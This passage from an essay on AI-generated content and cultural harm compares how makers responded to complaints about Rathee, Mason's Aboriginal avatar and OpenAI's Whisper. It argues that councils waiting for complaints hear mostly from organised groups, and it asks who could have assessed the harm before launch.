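The makers' responses did not match the strength of the complaints. Rathee gave the SGPC everything it asked of him, although its complaint was mainly about doctrine. Mason kept his avatar, and Māori critics of Whisper got no answer to a reasonable question about where the data came from. Pressure on the makers explains these responses better than the severity of the harm. A political party backed the SGPC, and Rathee faced threats of legal action. Māori critics could not put comparable pressure on a company in California. A council that waits for complaints will therefore hear most from organised groups, which is a reason to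 look for harm before launch.

The cases also differ in who could have assessed the harm beforehand. OpenAI decided which recordings to collect, so it could have assessed their use before training began. A company that sells a video generator could have predicted that somebody would create a realistic member of a minority and present him as a real person, though not Jarren in particular, and it could respond with labels that are hard to remove. Only Mason knew he was going to put an Aboriginal face on a wildlife channel, so he was in the best position to ask Aboriginal people about it first. But an individual with a social media account is the least likely of the three to fill in an assessment.
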